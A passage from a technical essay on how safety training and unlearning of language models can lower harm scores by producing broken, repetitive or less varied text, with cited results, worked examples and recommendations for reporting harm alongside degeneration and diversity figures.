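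The same classifier labelled CLICK's training samples and graded the finished models, which probably makes CLICK's toxicity score look better than it should. But human raters also found CLICK's replies less toxic than those of the other methods. They saw little difference in fluency. Against GeDi, for example, they preferred CLICK's fluency in 25 percent of comparisons and GeDi's in 23 percent. Their ratings do not measure variety, because they compared only one reply from each model at a time.

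### Fine-tuning on non-toxic text

GeDi did not lose variety in every comparison either. An earlier paper, *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), used several methods to detoxify GPT-2 Large, including GeDi and fine-tuning on the least toxic 2 percent of a web collection. Each model continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) later copied most of these results into a comparison with its own method. The table combines results from the two papers. Toxicity and distinct-2 mean the same as in the BlenderBot comparison.

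| Method | Toxicity | Distinct-2 | Perplexity in *DExperts* | Perplexity in *Quark* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2 Large) | 0.520 | 0.85 | 25.45 | 11.31 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 0.84 | 31.21 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.84 | 60.03 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.84 | 32.41 | 32.41 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.80 | 52.02 | not included |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.80 | not included | 12.47 |

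Fine-tuning on non-toxic text reduced toxicity by almost a third and left distinct-2 nearly unchanged, but it also made the text less fluent. The two papers differ on how much. *Quark* reports that perplexity rose from 11.31 to 31.21, an increase of 176 percent. The original figures put the starting perplexity at 25.45, which makes the increase 23 percent.

The smaller increase is more reliable because both of its numbers come from the same experiment. In a table caption, *Quark* credits the GPT-2 row to Liu and colleagues. The row's toxicity scores match theirs, but its perplexity does not. Perhaps Lu and colleagues recalculated the perplexity for GPT-2 and their own models but copied it for the other methods. In that case, Quark's 12.47 is comparable with GPT-2's 11.31 but not with the other methods' perplexities. *Quark*'s table for a second task has the same mismatch, with a perplexity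 of 11.42 for GPT-2 where the original has 29.28.

Quark reduced toxicity the most but slightly lowered distinct-2. It repeats a form of conditional training in which the model writes samples, a program sorts them by toxicity score and labels them, and the model trains on them with a KL penalty. In human comparisons with GPT-2, raters found Quark's text more fluent in 26 percent of cases and GPT-2's in 19 percent, so Quark's toxicity is probably not low because its text is nonsense.

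The two versions of DExperts also show the value of positive examples. The full method adjusts the base model's raw scores $u$ to $u + \alpha(u^+ - u^-)$, where $u^+$ comes from an "expert" model trained on non-toxic comments and $u^-$ from an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. In the version with only an anti-expert, the base model replaces the expert, and with $\alpha = 2$ the scores become $3u - 2u^-$. For tokens that the anti-expert scores equally, this is the same as dividing the temperature by three. That may partly explain why distinct-2 fell to 0.80 and distinct-3, the three-word version, to 0.73, compared with 0.84 on both for the full method.

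Very short outputs may have contributed to the drop in distinct-3. Liu and colleagues divided the number of different sequences by the length of the text, and a text of $L$ words contains only $L-2$ three-word sequences. A five-word output that repeated nothing would therefore score only 0.6.

### Marking outputs as harmful, broken or neither

To find out what replaced the harmful outputs, evaluators have to classify each output. They can judge separately whether it is harmful and whether it is broken. An output that is neither is usable, at least in a minimal sense. A few outputs will be both, such as a slur repeated fifty times. Evaluators should include these in the overall harm rate, since they would still offend a reader, and also report their number separately.

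A simple program can find most blank outputs by counting the characters other than spaces and line breaks. The minimum acceptable length depends on the prompts, because "Yes" fully answers some questions but is too short to be a story.

Seq-rep-4 detects most loops, but it misses a loop without spaces, which counts as a single word and so contains no four-word sequences. Counting repeated character sequences catches these loops. If "textt" repeats to fill 200 characters, the text has 193 eight-character sequences, of which only five are different, so 97 percent are repeats, which is above any reasonable cut-off.

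Detecting nonsense requires a classifier or a language model as judge. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) used a public classifier that estimates whether a text is gibberish. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the naturalness of each answer from 0 to 5, regardless of its content. A second rating measured how far the answer differed from the original. Separate ratings are useful because a judge that gives a single quality score might mark down a fluent refusal for being unhelpful.

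People should then check a sample, without knowing which model wrote each output. They need to read outputs that the detector passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose a detector flags 400 of 1,000 outputs as broken. Readers check 100 of the flagged outputs and agree on 90, then check 100 of the other 600 and find five more broken ones. The corrected estimate is

$$400 \times 0.90 + 600 \times 0.05 = 390.$$

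The two kinds of error nearly cancel here but may not for another model. A detector that works well on the baseline could miss a new kind of damage, as the single-character check did with Llama 2, so each model needs its own sample.

*Unlearning That Lasts* reports a comparison with human judgments on 360 queries. A language-model judge agreed closely with people on whether an answer revealed a fact that the model should have forgotten, while ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, agreed poorly. This doesn't show that the same judge can recognise gibberish. Testing that would require a separate comparison with human readers.

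### A thousand outputs before and after

Suppose evaluators collect one output for each of 1,000 prompts, before and after safety training, and no output is both harmful and broken.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 50 |
| Broken | 20 | 400 |
| Harmless and intact | 780 | 550 |
| Harm rate among all outputs | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Harm rate among intact outputs | 20.4% | 8.3% |

On its own, the 75 percent fall in the overall harm rate makes the training look more successful than it was. Among intact outputs, the harm rate fell by 59 percent, from 200 out of 980 before training to 50 out of 600 after it. The number of harmless, intact outputs also fell, from 780 to 550, so users would receive 29 percent fewer usable answers.

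The overall rate still matters because it measures how often users would see something harmful. The rate among intact outputs is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the model has learned to write harmful text less often when it writes properly.

### What the broken outputs conceal

Even the harm rate among intact outputs can mislead, because training may have broken the outputs for some kinds of prompt more than others. If the model breaks down mainly on provocative prompts, more of the intact outputs come from harmless prompts, and the rate falls even if the model hasn't learned to avoid harmful text. If it breaks down mainly on harmless prompts, the rate understates the improvement.

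Nobody knows what the 400 broken outputs would have contained if they had been intact. If all of them had been harmless, 50 of the 1,000 outputs would be harmful, or 5 percent. If all had been harmful, the total would be 450, or 45 percent. In general, for $N$ outputs of which $H$ are harmful and $B$ are broken, the rate with every output intact lies between

$$\frac{H}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{H+B}{N}.$$

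Before training, the same calculation gives a range of 20 to 22 percent. The range after training, 5 to 45 percent, includes all of it, so these totals don't prove that the model improved. If the broken outputs would have been harmful as often as the original model's intact ones, the rate after training would be about 13 percent. If more than about 39 percent of the broken outputs would have been harmful, the model did not improve.

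The range is even wider for OPT-1.3B after gradient ascent. If the 14 published samples are typical, about 93 percent of its answers to harmful questions were blank. In that case, the harm rate could have been anywhere from the measured 1 percent to 94 percent if every answer had been intact.

Evaluators can learn more by comparing the models' outputs prompt by prompt. The next table groups the prompts by what the original model wrote and shows two ways the totals in the example could have arisen.

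| Original output | Case 1: broken after training | Case 1: intact after training | Case 2: broken after training | Case 2: intact after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 150 | 50 | 20 | 180 |
| Broken | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmless | 230 | 550 | 360 | 420 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 |

In both cases, 50 of the 600 intact outputs are harmful after training. In case 1, the original model also wrote 50 harmful outputs for those 600 prompts, so the entire fall in the harm score came from broken text. In case 2, the original model wrote 180, so harm fell by 72 percent on the prompts where the model still writes intact text. The training in case 2 taught the model to avoid harm, but it also turned 360 harmless answers into broken text.

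A model may write something harmful on one attempt at a prompt and not on the next, so one output per prompt is a noisy measure. Collecting about 20 outputs per prompt from each model lets evaluators estimate how often it writes harmful text for each prompt. When a model breaks down on only some attempts, evaluators can also examine the intact ones. If it never writes an intact answer to a prompt, they still can't tell whether such an answer would be harmful, and more sampling won't help.

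### Gibberish in unlearning benchmarks

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, has had the same scoring problem. Li and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a small Llama model forget some of the invented authors in TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark. When asked about the professions of one author's parents, the model repeated the word "always" hundreds of times. It scored 0.00, a perfect score, on all three of the benchmark's measures of remaining knowledge.

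Several recent evaluations therefore score fluency as well as forgetting, but some of their measures would miss broken text. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) uses the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which is low for repetitive loops but high for random words, so it would miss the latter. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares a model's perplexity on existing texts before and after unlearning, dividing the later value by the earlier one. On the texts to be forgotten, this ratio should rise if the unlearning worked, but it would also rise if the model could no longer write coherently about their subject. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) measures fluency more directly by having GPT-4o rate the model's own answers.

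Dorna and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on TOFU with a Llama model of about a billion parameters. They ran their gibberish classifier on answers to questions about the authors the model was meant to forget, where damage is most likely. But they then reported a single utility score, the harmonic mean of the classifier's score and a measure of general performance. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two scores, though a good score on one can still partly offset a poor score on the other.

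GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with standard training on the remaining authors, scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.79 for utility. Dorna and colleagues combined these into an overall score of 0.87, the best of the eight methods. When they added a privacy score, which measures whether the model behaves like one that was never trained on the forgotten authors, GradDiff came last with 0.009. SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization, came first with 0.53, although it scored much lower for forgetting.

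The utility score of 0.79 doesn't show how much gibberish GradDiff produced. It combines fluency with one other component, and each has a maximum of 1, so neither can be lower than $0.79/(2-0.79)$, or about 0.65. The classifier measured GradDiff's fluency, but we can only infer from the combined score that it was between about 0.65 and 1.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports separate scores for several kinds of damage in a similar test. A method called JensUn scored 100 for forgetting, compared with 47.5 for negative preference optimization. The model trained with JensUn scored 45.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the original model's 45.1. But its score for recalling the authors it was supposed to remember fell from 0.737 to 0.208, and its win rate fell from 50 to 25.

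## Reporting the costs beside the safety gains

Readers can judge a safety result best when diversity loss and degenerate text appear beside it as separate figures. Developers can compute most of these figures from the outputs they already generated for the harm score, so reporting them adds little work.

### What to include

A full account of a safety-trained model contains, in this order:

1. The harm score, with a 95 percent interval and the number of outputs behind it.
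2. The share of broken outputs.
3. One measure of repetition within outputs, such as seq-rep-4.
4. One measure of diversity across outputs, such as self-BLEU, with the number of outputs per prompt.
5. The share of outputs that are both harmless and intact.
6. A capability result, such as accuracy on a standard benchmark.
7. The same figures for the baseline and, where they apply, for human text of the same kind and length.
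8. The decoding settings, including the token limit.
9. A few dozen outputs chosen at random, some of them from prompts likely to draw harmful text.

Reporting the capability result exposes damage like that in the six-objective study, where two models lost much of their ability while their diversity scores hardly changed. Random samples of a model's output can show problems that the scores miss. Readers know about the "textt" loop in Llama 2's answers only because Yao and colleagues printed those answers.

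The interval needs some care when harm is rare. Suppose 3 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. The usual symmetric interval runs from −0.04 to 0.64 percent, and a negative rate is impossible. The checklist that authors must complete for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, warns against such error bars, as the copy reprinted by Liu and colleagues in *RL-IF* shows. The Wilson interval avoids the problem. For a measured share $\hat p$ among $n$ outputs, with $z = 1.96$, it is

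$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

which gives 0.1 to 0.9 percent for 3 in 1,000.

### Three invented models

All the numbers in the next table are invented. They describe 4,000 outputs from each model, sampled at temperature 1 without top-p, and 4,000 human texts that contain nothing harmful. The intervals treat the outputs as independent. No output is both harmful and broken.

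| Measure | Baseline | Filtered | Unlikelihood | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as harmful (95% interval) | 2.0% (1.6–2.5) | 0.6% (0.4–0.9) | 0.3% (0.2–0.5) | 0.2% (0.1–0.4) |
| Broken | 2% | 3% | 12% | 1% |
| Seq-rep-4 | .010 | .012 | .090 | .006 |
| Self-BLEU | .30 | .38 | .31 | .27 |
| Harmless and intact | 96.0% | 96.4% | 87.7% | 98.8% |
| Benchmark accuracy | 42% | 41% | 40% | – |

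Each model is best on at least one measure. The unlikelihood model has the lowest harm score, half that of the filtered model, but it also has nine times the baseline's seq-rep-4 and the fewest usable outputs. The filtered model has the most usable outputs, but they resemble one another more than the other models' do. The baseline's outputs are the least repetitive and the most varied, but also the most harmful.

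Some of these rankings are uncertain. The unlikelihood model had 12 outputs flagged for harm and the filtered model had 24, a gap of about two standard errors. The filtered model beat the baseline in usable outputs by 0.4 points, less than one standard error, so the two are effectively tied. The unlikelihood model fell 8.3 points below the baseline on the same measure, a gap far too large to be chance.

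The human texts contain nothing harmful, so the 0.2 percent that the classifier flags are all false alarms. The unlikelihood model's 0.3 percent is therefore close to the lowest score this classifier can be expected to give, and a further reduction would mean little. The model's broken outputs create more uncertainty. If they would all have been harmful when intact, its harm rate would be 12.3 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the filtered model on the same assumption.

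### A single weighted score

A developer who has to pick one model might combine the figures into one. Let $H$ be the percentage of harmful outputs and $B$ the percentage of broken ones, and count each harmful output as $k$ broken ones:

$$\text{cost} = kH + B.$$

If a harmful output counts as $k$ times as bad as a degenerate one, the total penalty is $2.0k + 2$ for the baseline, $0.6k + 3$ for the filtered model and $0.3k + 12$ for the unlikelihood model. The baseline has the lowest penalty when $k$ is below about 0.7, the filtered model when $k$ is between that and 30, and the unlikelihood model when $k$ is above 30. Ranking the models by their share of harmless and intact outputs sets $k = 1$, so this seemingly neutral count treats an insult and a blank page as equally bad. Yao and colleagues, who argued that one harmful reply can undo hundreds of good ones, would presumably set $k$ in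 the hundreds and choose the unlikelihood model.

A weighted score therefore hides a judgement about how bad each fault is. This one also leaves out self-BLEU. Including it would require a second judgement, about how much similarity between outputs is as bad as a given amount of harm, and few developers could defend one.

Researchers often let a language model decide how to weigh safety against other qualities. In *DNAlign*, Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge model give each answer a single rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy, fluency and safety. They also reported separate measures, which did not always match the rating. Static RE, one of the methods they compared, adjusts a model's internal activations. On the open chat model Vicuna-7B, it raised the average reward (a learned score for safe and helpful answers) from 0.14 to 0.91 and made the answers slightly less repetitive,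 but the overall rating fell from 5.36 to 5.05. Reporting only the reward would have hidden this drop, and the rating alone does not show which quality got worse.

### A plot of the trade-off

Plotting harm on one axis and damage on the other avoids having to choose weights to combine them into one score. The models worth considering are those on the Pareto frontier, where no other model does better on one axis and at least as well on the other. Korbak and colleagues plotted harm against divergence from GPT-3 this way. Of their five alternatives to standard training, only conditional training was on the frontier in all three tasks.

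The choice of damage metric can change which models are on the frontier. When harm is plotted against seq-rep-4, all three invented models are on it, because each reduction in harm comes with more repetition. When harm is plotted against self-BLEU, the filtered model is no longer on the frontier, because the unlikelihood model beats it on both axes. A developer who published only the second plot would make filtering look pointless by leaving out the filtered model's lower repetition.

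The frontier also doesn't separate good trade-offs from bad ones. The filtered model scores 1.4 points lower on harm than the baseline and produces one point more broken outputs, while the unlikelihood model lowers harm by only another 0.3 points and adds nine points of broken outputs. Even a model that prints nothing belongs on the frontier, because its harm score is zero. Adding more measures makes this problem worse, because a model can stay on the frontier by being best on just one of them.

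### A limit fixed in advance

In the third approach, the developer sets a limit on damage before seeing the results, then picks the least harmful model within that limit. If the limit is 5 percent broken outputs, the filtered model is the choice. If the developer also requires self-BLEU to stay below .35, the filtered model also fails, and only the baseline remains.

The limit should apply to the upper end of the interval. The filtered model's share of broken outputs is 3 percent, and with 4,000 outputs the interval runs from 2.5 to 3.6 percent, which is below the 5 percent limit. With only 200 outputs, the upper end would be 6.4 percent, and the developer could not claim to have met the limit.

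A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a model came to the limit. A model with 4.9 percent broken outputs counts the same as one with 1 percent, so developers have no reason to reduce damage further once they are under the limit. The limit is a value judgement, as $k$ is, but a developer who publishes it beforehand can't adjust it to favour a particular model. This makes a limit the best of the three for deciding what to release. Developers should still report the separate figures and the plot with the decision, so that readers can apply their own limits.

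### When less variety is acceptable

There are good reasons to doubt that lost diversity is always harmful, although limits on self-BLEU are based on that assumption. A model trained to avoid insults, for example, should differ from the text it learned from. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few dominant kinds, and Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, calls the deliberate removal of toxic output "healthy mode collapse".

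Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variety is good depends on the purpose. Creative work and fair representation of social groups require varied outputs, while factual accuracy and safety require uniform ones. A single prompt can require both. For example, someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should hear about a range of treatments but never be given a dangerous dose, however often they ask.

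Refusals are the clearest case where a model's answers should not vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with different random seeds and found that they often refused a request in one run and complied in another. The average rate of these flips rose from 7.8 percent at temperature 0 to 19.4 percent at temperature 1. A single sample per prompt agreed with the verdict from many samples 92.5 percent of the time. If a model refuses a dangerous request nine times in ten, one sample will usually make it look safe, while three samples have a 27 percent chance of including at least one compliant answer.

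Some apparent losses on harmless questions may not be losses of useful content. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, sampling five answers to each open-ended question. On a set of controversial questions, the average word overlap between answers rose from 0.17 for the original model to 0.36 for the chat model. But the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long, and a single one often covered points that the original model had spread over several. The chat model also presented both sides far more often. GPT-4 tended to rate the original model's answers as unhelpful when they contained something that the chat model left out. Lake and colleagues conclude that the drop in diversity comes mostly from quality control and the merging of information.

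Greater length may also explain some of the rise in overlap, since long answers share more common words. If anything, this strengthens their case.

Counting only good outputs can reverse the finding that post-training reduces diversity. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that, by this measure, models had more diversity of meaning after post-training than before it. Among the good outputs, models tuned on human preferences repeated the same meaning more often than models that had only been fine-tuned on examples, but they produced so many more good outputs that they still expressed more distinct meanings. For instance, a model with 80 good answers out of 100, half of them duplicates, offers 40 different good answers, twice as many as a model with 20 good answers and no duplicates.

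These arguments work less well for tasks where a user wants several different outputs. One long answer can cover five opinions about a controversy, but it can't merge five short stories. When Karouzos and colleagues had versions of Olmo 3 write 16 stories per prompt, the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different stories, fell from 6.9 for the original model to about 2.6 for the fully trained ones. A judge preferred the trained models' stories in more than 97 percent of comparisons. The removal of wrong answers does not explain the lost diversity, because stories have no wrong answers.

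Rios-Sialer similarly cautions against reading too much into "healthy" collapse, because training that removes an unwanted kind of output may remove others that nobody meant to lose. Dhingra cites research in which reward models, which score answers during training, penalised African American English. A safety gain obtained this way also narrows the model's harmless writing.

### Separating harmless from harmful prompts

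Developers could resolve most of the disagreement by reporting variety separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a quarter of the test prompts are harmful, and the baseline's self-BLEU is .30 on both kinds. If the filtered model scores .38 overall, that could be an average of .31 on harmless prompts and .59 on harmful ones, which would mean it answers harmful prompts in much the same words each time and has lost almost no variety elsewhere. But it could also be an average of .40 on harmless prompts and .32 on harmful ones. The model would then have become less varied in ordinary use, and the objection would not apply.

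Harmless prompts also need to be divided by task, because users don't always want variety. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sorted tasks into eight categories and stated which differences matter to a user in each. A question with one correct answer needs no variety, a mathematics problem allows different methods but not different answers, and a story should vary in things like plot and setting. None of the categories covers requests that a model should refuse.

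| Prompts | Desired behaviour | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | The same safe decision every time | Harm score, and share of prompts with mixed decisions |
| Harmless, one correct answer | The same correct answer | Accuracy |
| Harmless, open-ended | Different content | Self-BLEU or Vendi score, compared with the baseline |

Harmful requests need both figures, because a model that always complies is perfectly consistent. A model can refuse consistently without using identical wording, and it can still respond to what the person needs, which Dhingra describes as a softer alternative to flat refusal. The share of broken outputs also matters on these prompts, because a model that always produces repetitive loops would count as consistent too.

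Jain and colleagues tested whether their categories help measure diversity. Annotators judged whether pairs of GPT-4o's answers differed in a way that mattered. Three language-model judges, told which kind of difference was relevant, had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the annotators' majority vote, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.28 for compression. The judges' advantage was smaller on creative writing, the most important case for a safety comparison. There they scored between 0.67 and 0.87, and embedding distance scored 0.79. Given these results and the small sample of 105 pairs, an embedding measure remains a reasonable choice for open-ended prompts.

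The split depends on someone deciding which prompts are harmful, and developers could make a model look better by putting borderline prompts in the harmful group, where similar responses don't count against it. Fixing the list of prompts before testing, with borderline prompts in a separate group, would prevent this.

### What recent work discloses

Researchers sometimes publish such figures, but not always where readers will see them. *RL-IF* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports toxicity and training speed in its main results on language models and compares text quality at equal toxicity in an appendix. That comparison covers much of the list but doesn't include human text or the share of broken outputs.

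*DNAlign*, from the same month, reports a "diversity" score in its main table and states in its abstract that the method does not sacrifice diversity. The score is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are not repeats, counted within each response, so it measures only repetition within a response. Dang and colleagues may well be right that their method preserves variety across outputs, but this score doesn't test that. The main table also gives no uncertainty intervals, and its average reward combines safety with helpfulness, so it doesn't show the rate of harmful answers.

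In the *Beam* report, the model's developers don't state how much text they filtered out. Without that figure, outsiders can't build a control that discards the same amount of text at random, or tell how much loss of diversity to expect.

Guidelines put little pressure on authors to do better. The NeurIPS checklist has items on test settings, error bars and what the error bars cover, but none on repetition or diversity, so a paper on safety training could satisfy it with a harm score alone. *The Instability of Safety* also describes a single output per prompt as standard practice in safety benchmarks, but measuring how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary takes more than one. It recommends taking at least three samples per prompt and reporting a stability figure beside the pass rate. Three samples would be enough to expose many prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes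 answers, but self-BLEU and the Vendi score need more.

Rios-Sialer proposes making diversity measurements a required part of safety reporting, with stricter rules for high-stakes uses. Under this proposal, a developer would name the prompts and the statistic, because an average over all uses can hide low diversity in some of them. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. By default, it usually made the nurse a woman in a relationship with a man, but it wrote more same-sex couples when the opening words made the nurse male. An auditor can check a claim about named prompts by sampling the model and scoring the outputs, but a general assurance that the model's writing is still diverse is too vague to test.
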